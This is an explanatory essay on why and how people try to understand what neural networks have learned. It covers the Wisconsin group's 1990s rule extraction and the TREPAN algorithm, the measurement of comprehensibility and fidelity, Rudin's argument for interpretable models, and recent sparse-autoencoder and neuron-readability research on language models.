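# Why it matters that people can understand what neural networks have learned

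## Learned representations and the four reasons for wanting to read them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Given enough text or labelled photographs, the training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's answers are mostly right. Those numbers hold everything the network has learned. They often work very well, but a person who opens the file containing them finds columns of decimals and no explanation of what the answers depend on.

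A representation is the internal form in which a neural network holds what it has learned or is processing. People were asking whether and why they need to understand that form before today's AI systems existed. In the 1990s, Mark Craven, Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the question using small networks that classified DNA sequences and heart patients. They wanted readable networks so that people could have confidence in them, make discoveries from them, explain individual decisions, and check how training had changed the knowledge that experts supplied beforehand.

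### A network small enough to work through by hand

Suppose two medicines, A and B, treat the same illness. Taking one is enough, taking neither leaves the patient untreated, and taking both is an overdose. A network has to sort patients into "well treated" and "not well treated". It has two input units, one per medicine, which take the value 1 if the patient is on that medicine and 0 if not. The input units connect to two hidden units, H1 and H2, which connect to a single output unit. Every connection has a weight, and every hidden or output unit has a bias, a number that sets how close it is to responding before any signal arrives.

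A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, then adds up the products and the bias. It passes the total through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the unit's activation. Let the numbers be these:

- H1 has weight 6 from A, weight 6 from B and bias −3.
- H2 has weight 6 from A, weight 6 from B and bias −9.
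- The output has weight 10 from H1, weight −10 from H2 and bias −5.

For a patient on A alone, H1 receives 6 − 3 = 3, which gives an activation of 0.95. H2 receives 6 − 9 = −3, which gives 0.05. The output unit then receives 9.5 − 0.5 − 5 = 4, for an activation of 0.98, and anything above 0.5 counts as "well treated". The same arithmetic covers every possible patient:

| Patient takes | H1 | H2 | Output |
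|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| B only | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| both | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

In practice, training sets the weights. It usually starts with small random weights, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose that early in training H1 has an activation of 0.6 for the patient on A alone, and the output is 0.4 when it should be 1. Under cross-entropy, a common measure of error for yes-or-no tasks, the slope of the error with respect to the weight from H1 to the output is (0.4 − 1) × 0.6 = −0.36. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight would reduce the error, and a training step of size 0.1 raises it by 0.036. For weights further back, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates each one's share of the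 error by passing the error backwards along the connections. After many such steps the network gives good answers, but training has not recorded any reasons along the way.

A trained network is hard to understand by reading its weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons, starting with the number of weights. One weight is easy enough to understand, but a typical network of the time had hundreds or thousands, and the largest networks now have many billions. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, had already attributed the difficulty to these "large assemblages of real-valued parameters."

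The toy network shows that weights can be hard to interpret even when there are only a few. Both weights leading out of A are positive, but A can move the output either way, depending on B. Adding A raises the output from 0.01 to 0.98 for a patient taking neither, and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.01 for a patient already on B. This happens because A acts through both H1, which pushes the output up, and H2, which pushes it down, and the balance between them depends on B. With two inputs, a four-line table covers every case. One of the Wisconsin tasks took 57 positions of DNA as input, each holding one of four letters, so a full table would need more than 10^34 lines.

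The network represents "exactly one medicine" as a pattern across two hidden units, with H1 high and H2 low, rather than in a single unit. A high H1 is also part of the pattern for "both". This is a small example of a distributed representation, in which a pattern of activation across several units encodes a meaningful property and each unit helps encode several properties. Such patterns are hard to untangle in a network with thousands of unlabeled hidden units.

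The answers alone don't reveal the pattern either. We can change the weights so that H1 has weights of 6 from A and −6 from B, H2 has the reverse, both have a bias of −3, and the output has weights of 10 from each with a bias of −5. H1 then responds only to patients on A alone, and H2 only to patients on B alone. The new network sorts all four kinds of patient exactly as the old one did, but in a different way, so even a complete record of the answers can't distinguish the two networks.

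*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the uses of the word "representation" in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. On the most permissive, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A stricter usage requires that the information be useful for the system's goals, or be in a format that later stages could work with. The strictest requires that the system actually use it. If we set the weight from H2 to the output to zero in the first version of the toy network, H2 still carries information about double dosing, but the output no longer depends on it, and the network now classifies overdosed patients as well treated. Finding information inside a network is therefore only a start on explaining its answers, which also requires finding out which information the network uses.

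### How the Wisconsin list came together

The group gave its reasons for wanting to read networks in different papers. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) wanted to understand the features that hidden units build during training. Because people could not understand these features, they could not pass them along for use on related problems. They also wanted to see how training had changed the rules they had put into the network at the start. Around the same time, Towell and Shavlik opened *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* by saying that it is hard to trust a network with a real-world problem without explanations of its decisions. They added that it is hard to transfer what the network has learned.

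The earliest longer list of reasons appears to be in Shavlik's November 1992 technical report, *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*. Shavlik wrote that extracting rules from a trained network can help people understand what the "black box" has learned. It would also make a scientifically interesting discovery explicit, let the system explain its future decisions, and allow another system, such as a planner, to use the results. The list omits refinement, the correction of existing knowledge by training on examples, because it is a stage of the framework itself, in which rules go into a network, training improves them, and the improved rules come out.

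Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's remark about his last theorem, because in both cases there is good evidence of a wonderful discovery but no account of what it is. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, also wrote that networks were often criticized for being hard to understand.

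*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, a program that builds a readable decision tree to imitate a network. The paper gives only two reasons, confidence and discovery, for wanting to understand what a network has learned. Craven's thesis, a year later, gives the full list of five: validation, discovery, explanation, improving predictive accuracy, and refinement. The list follows a postulate by Ryszard Michalski that a machine's findings should resemble what a human expert would write.

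In the 1995 paper, designers and users "must understand" how a system reaches its decisions if they are to be confident in it. In the thesis, users "often want to know". The later wording makes understanding a common wish rather than a condition of confidence, and it matters a good deal which is right. Craven also moved reuse, which had been on the lists of 1991 and 1992, out of comprehensibility and into a separate criterion, the flexibility of the form in which a program stores what it has learned. That seems the right place for it, because a planner or a database needs results in pieces it can run, whether or not anyone understands them.

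The thesis also separates two goals people have for machine learning. One is performance, a system that does a job. Craven's examples are ALVINN, which learned to steer a motor vehicle, and GRAIL, which learned to recognise genes in DNA. The other is insight into the data. A steering system can be useful even if nobody understands it, but a model built for insight is of little use until someone can read it. Many projects have both goals, which can conflict because the method that predicts best is often not the one that people can read. On a set of heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik found that networks classified 84.5% of new cases correctly, against 71.0% for C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. They wanted the networks' accuracy in a form that people could follow.

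In their working paper *Rule Extraction*, Craven and Shavlik (1999) judged that after nearly a decade of research, rule extraction had had less impact than it should have, though the need for it was greater than ever.

### What each reason asks for, and who gains

Reading a trained network may also help its designer make it more accurate. How well a network learns depends heavily on the input variables its designer chooses, and a designer who can see what the network relies on may think of better ones. In a 1993 paper listed among the publications of the University of Wisconsin Machine Learning Research Group, Craven and Shavlik compared two ways of presenting DNA for the task of finding genes. One used single letters, and the other used codons, the groups of three letters that each specify one building block of a protein. Both networks and decision trees did significantly better with codons,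 and automatic methods for constructing new input variables failed to close the gap. Biologists already knew about codons, but on a less familiar problem, reading a trained network might be what first gives the designer the idea for a better input.

Here the designer wants a better network, and an ordinary test score can measure the improvement. Understanding is only one means to that, and a designer who gets the same accuracy another way loses nothing. In a 1996 paper on the same list, for example, Kevin Cherkauer and Shavlik ranked candidate sets of input variables with quick statistical measures, which didn't require reading a trained network. For the remaining four reasons, someone's understanding is part of the goal.

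People can have justified confidence in a system only if they understand its learned representation. Craven calls this reason "validation". Users want to know how the system arrives at its decisions, especially when it is in a position of trust, as in medical diagnosis. This benefits the operator, the hospital or agency that deploys the system and has to answer for it.

Scientific discovery is one reason to understand a learned representation. A network may have learned relationships in the data whose importance nobody had recognised, but they are of no use to a science until someone can read them. Scientists benefit from reading them, and may not care whether anyone ever uses the network.

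To explain a single decision, people also need to understand the representation, but only the part that affected that decision. Craven lists explanation separately from validation because some fields don't require a complete description of the model. The thesis does not say who the explanation is for. The person with the most at stake is the one the decision affects, such as a patient or a rejected loan applicant.

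Refinement requires people to understand the trained representation and how it differs from the knowledge the network started with. Experts write down a domain theory, a set of rules about the task that may be incomplete or partly wrong. A method such as the group's KBANN turns the rules into a starting network, and training on examples then alters them. Unless someone can put these changes into readable form, the experts get a better predictor but can't use what it learned to improve their theory.

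## What counts as comprehensible, and how it is measured

Every reason for reading a network depends on somebody understanding it, so researchers need a way to tell whether anyone does. Craven defines comprehensibility as how easily people can inspect and understand a model. Comprehensibility depends on the reader as well as the model, so it is harder to measure than accuracy.

The two-medicine network showed that neither accuracy nor access to the weights makes a model comprehensible. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for anyone to follow and for one that its owner keeps secret. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but leaves the model just as complicated.

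A convincing explanation can also make people feel they understand a network when they don't, so that feeling is poor evidence of understanding. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a 2018 survey by Weld and Bansal, describes two findings from psychology that support this. Koehler found that merely giving people an explanation for a claim makes them think the claim more likely to be true. Lombrozo found that people preferred explanations with one clause to longer ones, even when the longer ones were more probable.

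A description of a network can be easy to read but wrong about the network. Fidelity measures a description's accuracy separately from its readability, as the share of inputs on which the description gives the same answer as the network.

### From a readable form to a test on people

Under Michalski's 1983 comprehensibility postulate, which Craven quotes, a learning program should produce symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same observations. Each part of a description should be a single chunk of information that translates directly into ordinary language, and the whole should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts. The rule "The treatment works if the patient takes exactly one of the two medicines" meets this standard, but the nine weights and biases of a network that computes the same rule do not.

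The postulate concerns the form of the description, so a system can satisfy it without anyone checking whether a reader has learned anything. It also fits discovery badly, because if a network has found something that experts missed, a true description of it may look unlike anything they would have written.

Donald Michie's three criteria for machine learning, from 1988, bring in the reader:

- Weak: the program predicts better as it gets more data.
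- Strong: the program also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form.
- Ultra-strong: the program also teaches this to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the training data.

An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion. The comparison in the ultra-strong criterion matters because people can often spot a pattern in the examples without the machine's help.

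In December 2016, 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück took part in what appears to have been the first test of the ultra-strong criterion. They had to work out what made something "exothermic" in an invented chemistry problem. The answer had the same structure as the relation "grandparent", but used unfamiliar names. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, had found four rules that defined the relation.

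Twenty-two of the students first looked for the rule themselves in the examples and answered seven questions about new cases. They then read Metagol's rules and answered another set of similar questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task first, then read the rules and answered the questions.

Only one of the 22 students found the right rule. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven before reading Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice might explain part of the rise, but students who started with the rules averaged 4.33, still well above 1.76, so reading the rules clearly helped. However, the test covered a single relation, all the students had experience of logic programming, and the rules did not come from a neural network. Researchers have since tried something similar with a neural network, teaching chess grandmasters ideas from the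 program AlphaZero.

The Osnabrück experiment came with a definition of comprehensibility that applies to any description. It is the average accuracy with which people from a given group can use the description to classify new cases after studying it briefly. Weld and Bansal prefer to judge a model by whether people can predict how changing an input variable would change the output. Suppose a model decides whether a review is positive by adding up a weight for every word. People can't add thousands of weights in their heads, but they can look up the weight for "dreadful" to see how removing that word would change the total. In the two-medicine network, looking up a weight doesn't show what changing an input would do.

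### How TREPAN builds a tree from a network

TREPAN builds a decision tree, a series of questions about an input in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final class. When a program such as C4.5 learns a tree from the data alone, every question splits the examples into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom are based on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this problem by using the network as an oracle, which can classify any input on request.

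Extracting a decision tree from a network begins with running the training examples through the network and replacing their labels with the network's answers. If the network misclassifies a patient, a good tree does too, because it is meant to describe the network.

Before choosing a question, TREPAN gathers a minimum number of inputs that would reach that point in the tree, which Craven set at 10,000 for the main experiments. The heart-disease data contain only 303 patients, so TREPAN makes up most of the inputs. It draws a value for each input variable from the distribution of values in the training data, consistent with the answers to the questions higher up. The network then classifies these invented patients.

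Sampling from realistic values focuses the tree on inputs that are likely to occur. When Craven instead sampled evenly from all possible inputs, fidelity was considerably worse in three of six domains. But TREPAN samples the variables largely independently, so it can generate combinations that never occur. On a telephone-fault task with many known dependencies between variables, its trees had a fidelity of 89.3% with generated inputs and over 95% without them.

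TREPAN chooses a question by first finding the single condition that is most informative about the network's answer. It then tries to extend this condition into an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true. At each step it adds a condition and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. It keeps the change only if the new rule is more informative and divides the inputs in a significantly different way.

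M-of-N rules suit neural networks because a unit adds up its weighted inputs. For example, a unit might have a bias of −6 and a weight of 4 from each of three yes-or-no inputs. Its total is −6, −2, 2 or 6 when zero, one, two or three inputs are on, so its activation exceeds 0.5 only when at least two are on. A tree that tests one condition at a time needs five questions to express this, but one 2-of-3 question is enough.

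TREPAN also has to decide which branch to extend next. It gives each unfinished branch *n* a score:

score(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

Here reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 60% of inputs reach one branch, where agreement is 90%, and 10% reach another, where agreement is 60%. Their scores, reach × (1 − fidelity), are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. TREPAN extends the branch with more inputs first, even though the tree is much less faithful on the other.

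A branch ends when the network has given the same answer to every input tested there and enough inputs have been tested. If people will tolerate a share ε of exceptions, the number of inputs required is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z depends on how confident they want to be. For 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs get the same answer, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 51.4, so 52 inputs are needed.

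The user can also limit the size of the whole tree. Craven allowed up to 31 questions and held back a tenth of the training data to see which tree in the growing sequence agreed best with the network. Finally, TREPAN merges branches that all lead to the same class.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size in practice

Craven and Shavlik measure fidelity on test examples that TREPAN has not used:

fidelity = (test examples on which the tree and the network agree) ÷ (all test examples)

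Accuracy uses the same calculation, with the true class in place of the network's answer. A tree and a network can differ in accuracy only because of examples on which they disagree, so the gap can't be larger than 1 − fidelity. If fidelity is 96%, for example, the tree's accuracy is within four percentage points of the network's.

The table gives Craven's results for three tasks: recognising DNA that codes for proteins, diagnosing heart disease, and recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The sizes are averages over several trees.

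| | Protein-coding DNA | Heart disease | Promoters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 94.1% | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 93.1% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 90.4% | 74.6% | 85.0% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 96.0% | 89.1% |
| Questions in TREPAN tree | 9.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| Questions in C4.5 tree | 153.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 |
| Conditions in TREPAN tree | 70.5 | 24.4 | 105.5 |
| Conditions in C4.5 tree | 153.3 | 15.5 | 7.0 |

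C4.5 does better on the heart data here than the 71.0% in the 1995 paper, but TREPAN's advantage is still large and statistically significant. The advantage is also significant for protein-coding DNA, but not for promoters. Craven chose these domains because networks did better in them than standard tree programs, so the results show what TREPAN can do when a network has an advantage, not how often networks have one.

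Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, which can be misleading. Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four questions agreed with the network in 89% to 92% of situations, depending on the traffic. Most of the disagreements came where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so they mattered little. In a medical system, the 10% of cases where the tree and the network disagree could be the rare patients for whom a mistake is most dangerous.

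### What the size of a tree leaves out

Craven acknowledged that comprehensibility is hard to measure and used tree size as a stand-in, assuming that simpler descriptions are easier to understand. One of the protein-coding trees in the thesis shows the problem with this measure. It has only two questions, but one asks whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, and the other whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular codon, and more than 150 million combinations satisfy the 14-of-28 question. Counting conditions instead of questions gives a more realistic size of 41, so Craven reported both counts.

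Neither count measures whether the conditions mean anything to the reader. Three of the 13 conditions are that the codons TAA, TAG and TGA are absent. A biologist will recognise these codons as the signals that end a protein and see why they should be missing from the middle of a stretch that codes for one, but other readers won't.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) calls a model interpretable if people can understand how it gets from input to output, and explainable if they can also connect this with what they know about the subject. The biologist understands the missing stop signals in both ways, and the outsider only in the first.

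Sometimes a readable model doesn't fit existing knowledge. The first question in one of TREPAN's heart-disease trees classifies a patient as healthy if at least 4 of 10 conditions hold. Two of the ten are typical angina and high fasting blood sugar, which a doctor would normally consider warning signs. The question is easy to read, but Michalski's expert is unlikely to write it. The odd conditions might reflect the particular patients in the data, a mistake by the network, or the inputs that TREPAN generated, but the doctor can at least see that there is something to investigate.

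Short descriptions can also be hard to use. In an earlier experiment at Osnabrück, 78 students read definitions of family relations written as logic programs. They did worst on "ancestor", which only 32 of them could name. Its definition was shorter than one of those for "great-grandparent", so counting symbols would not have predicted the difficulty. The definition was probably hard because it refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or an ancestor of a parent), though tiredness may have contributed, since "ancestor" always came last.

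### Imitating a network and reading its internals

TREPAN uses none of the network's weights to produce a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the network's answers. The same tree would describe both versions of the two-medicine network. Anyone who wants to know how a network reaches its answers has to examine its units and weights.

A surrogate can therefore match a model's outputs without computing them in the same way. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

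Closer agreement between the surrogate and COMPAS would not show which input variables affect the COMPAS score. An investigator with permission to query COMPAS could test this without examining the model's internals, by changing each variable while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the score changed.

The better approach depends on the purpose. For scientific discovery, a surrogate is often enough, because scientists can check the pattern against new data and needn't care whether the network used it in the same way. They may still miss a useful new feature that the network has built from the input variables. TREPAN's trees use only the original variables, so a scientist may have to look inside the network to find such a feature.

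For deciding whether to trust a network, a surrogate gives a good picture of how the network behaves on common inputs, and could show that the network relies on something silly. It is a poor guide to rare or unfamiliar inputs, because TREPAN is designed to concentrate on likely ones. Reading the network's internals could help with those inputs, if people can do it.

A bank can sometimes explain a single decision without using a surrogate or examining the network's internals. If a rejected applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the result, the bank can change the income and run the network again. But to explain what the network computed, the bank would have to examine the internals.

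The reason to examine a network's internal units is strongest when the goal is to refine existing rules. In a KBANN network, many units start out representing particular rules that experts wrote, so people can compare a unit after training with its original rule. TREPAN doesn't use this correspondence and may describe the network in quite different terms. Craven suggested that extracting rules from individual units might work better for such networks. But training often leaves much of their structure as hard to understand as any other network's, so Craven thought that combining the two methods might be best.

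### Why not train a readable model from the start?

Rudin thinks people should not use surrogates to justify high-stakes decisions. If a surrogate matched the network perfectly, the network would be unnecessary. If it doesn't, some of its explanations are wrong (one in ten at 90% agreement), and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. It would be better to train a model that people can read, because then the explanation is the model itself.

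*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This is hard to prove, since failing to find such a model doesn't mean that there isn't one.

Craven had already explained why someone who cares about comprehensibility might still use a neural network. Every learning method favours some kinds of pattern over others, and the patterns that networks favour suit some problems better. Few symbolic methods of the time could handle certain control or sequence problems at all, and networks generalised better on other tasks. Craven's thesis also presents BBP, a program that trains simple networks with few connections so that people can follow them.

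The heart-disease results partly support both sides. TREPAN's tree was not significantly less accurate than the network, so a readable model of similar accuracy did exist, as Rudin would expect. But neither of the two standard tree programs Craven tried could find one from the data alone, and the better of them reached only 76.2% accuracy, so the network was needed to train the tree. A hospital could then have used TREPAN's tree to make the diagnoses and stopped using the network, and the tree's imperfect fidelity to the network would no longer matter. I think this is the best answer to the objection.

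Rudin also argues that people usually lose little accuracy by choosing a simple model, because simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on tables of data with meaningful variables. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

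Readable models have also improved since C4.5. A generalised additive model gives each input variable its own curve and adds up the results:

*y* = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

People can plot each curve and see what its variable contributes. Some versions add terms for pairs of variables, which people can view as heat maps. The two-medicine problem needs such a term, because the effect of one medicine depends on the other.

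Recent comparisons suggest that readable models often perform nearly as well as black boxes on tabular data, but not always. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets using macro F1, which weights every class equally and has a maximum of 1. The best readable model came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and was 0.064 behind on the other. That result depends on counting XNNTab as readable. It is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to turn its activations into features that people can describe. If only logistic regression and ordinary decision trees count as readable, the gap ranges from about 0.015 to 0.19.

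*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen readable methods on 216 tables. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, a kind of additive model, performed best at predicting quantities. Methods that aim for especially sparse models took significantly longer to train, so making a model readable can increase computing time as well as reduce accuracy.

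According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), large collections of decision trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data, and additive models remain competitive with networks, particularly on small datasets. Deep networks generally do best when data is plentiful.

Rudin's argument is harder to make for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. For language, no model designed to be readable performs nearly as well as the large networks.

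A decision tree like TREPAN's is not much help with language models either, because it needs a fixed list of input variables and a small set of possible answers, and open-ended conversation has neither. The remaining option is to examine the model's internals, but outsiders often can't do this because, as Gambhir and colleagues point out, many language models are proprietary.

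## Whether the internals of large networks can be read

All four Wisconsin arguments depend on people being able to produce an account of a network that is both readable and true. For the two-medicine network, someone can do this by hand with a four-line table. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody gives its hidden units a meaning in advance, so such an account may be impossible to produce.

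Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outside researchers record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a long list of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which adds to its numbers. The layers contain thousands of hidden units much like H1 and H2, which researchers usually call neurons. The obvious first step is to pick a neuron, collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and work out what they have in common.

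### Why one neuron seemed to mean several things

This method soon ran into a problem, because some neurons seem to have several unrelated meanings. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation from 2023, gives the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

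The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis. If every feature had its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 features, and it would be useful to represent many more. The hypothesis is that the network gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and lets the patterns overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it like this:

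**x** = *a*₁**f**₁ + *a*₂**f**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**f**ₘ

Here **x** is the list of activations, each **f** is the direction of one feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than neurons, but on any one input nearly all the *a*'s are zero.

Suppose two neurons have to store three features of a text, and the network spaces their directions evenly around a circle:

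- French: (1, 0)
- law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- cooking: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the two products, and replacing a negative sum with zero. An English contract gives activations of (−0.5, 0.87). The reading for law is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The sum for French is −0.5 and the sum for cooking is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so both become zero, and all three readings are correct.

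A French recipe has two of the features, so the activations add up to (0.5, −0.87). French and cooking each read 0.5 instead of 1 because they interfere with each other. If all three features are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and none of them can be detected. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. With thousands of neurons instead of two, a huge number of directions can fit with little interference.

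Someone who studied only the first neuron would be baffled, because its activation is −0.5 for both contracts and recipes. If large networks work this way, people need to find the directions before they can read the internals.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that people train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

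**z** = *f*(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = *W*_d**z** + **b**_d

The first step turns the activations **x** into **z**, a list of how strongly each dictionary item is present. The function *f* sets most of these strengths to zero. The second step multiplies each item's direction, a column of *W*_d, by its strength and adds everything up to get **x̂**, an approximate copy of the original activations. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over many inputs:

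loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second is the sum of the strengths in **z**, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much sparsity matters. Suppose λ is 0.1, the dictionary holds the three directions above, and the activations are (1, 0). Strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both copy the activations perfectly, because the extra amounts in the second set cancel. The loss is 0.1 for the first set and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses only the French direction.

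The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly features are present. For example, lowering the strength of French from 1 to 0.95 makes the copy slightly worse but reduces the loss to 0.0975. Some newer versions drop the penalty and instead allow only a fixed number of items to be active at once.

Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 items on the 2,304 activations at a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 500 million tokens of text. People interpret each item as they would a neuron, by looking at the texts that activate it. Early dictionaries had items for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and developers soon built dictionaries for models as large as GPT-4.

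The loss rewards only short and accurate copies, not dictionary items that mean something or match a feature that the network uses. Researchers hoped that the network's real features would also make the best dictionary.

### What disappointed people about the dictionaries

By 2025 there was considerable evidence against that hope. Korznikov and colleagues list studies in which dictionaries did poorly on practical tasks, worked on one set of data but not on another, and changed with the autoencoder's settings and random starting weights. One recurring fault is absorption, in which an item for a general property stays off whenever a narrower item covers the case. An item that seems to mean "begins with S" might then stay off for some word beginning with S, and a person relying on it would get no warning.

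Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also find the true features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four kinds of autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right number of active items. When all features were equally common, three of the four reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions (one found three of the 3,200). The fourth, which strictly limits how many items can be active on each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth found only 43% and the others found 7% to 9%. They mostly missed the rare features, which is worrying for anyone looking for unusual behaviour.

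Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so the group compared ordinary dictionaries with partly random ones. They fixed the directions at random values in some, fixed what activates each item in others, and in the rest let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. If the usual scores measure whether a dictionary has found real features, the partly random ones should score much worse.

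| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly weaker evidence against fully trained dictionaries than it appears, because a direction that starts at random can still learn something useful if it can turn by up to 37 degrees, as the limit allowed. Fully trained dictionaries may also contain many real features, but a good score on these measures is not enough to show that they do.

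### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the untangling had been unnecessary. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover the cat-and-car neuron and propose superposition. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, says that researchers misread this early evidence.

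On the new reading, the neuron responds to a V shape, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. People can find a connection between almost any two pictures, so the explanation needs to predict something new, and it does this fairly well. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

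Cammarata also experimented on InceptionV1, the image network that contains this neuron. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. Instead, their neurons stood for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is better evidence than the V shape because Cammarata varied the supposed cause and looked for the effect. But it comes from image networks, and language models may be different.

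Cammarata thinks that most neurons in language models that seem to mix unrelated meanings are the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might reasonably conclude that its meanings were unrelated.

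### Why 1.7%, 70% and 90% are not comparable

The essay estimates that about 90% of a language model is readable, and reports often compare this with a figure of 1.7% from 2023. A third figure, 70%, comes from Hindustan Times.

| | 1.7% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit counted | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
| Evidence | automatic explanations for 307,200 neurons | random sample of 500 | preliminary audit |
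| Standard | the most generous measure used in 2023 | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |

In the 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron and then used it to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the actual activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 explanations, about a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure is already lenient.

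GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The standards are quite different, since a neuron could have one main meaning even if a short explanation predicts its activations badly. Sampling error matters much less, because with 500 neurons it is only about four percentage points either way.

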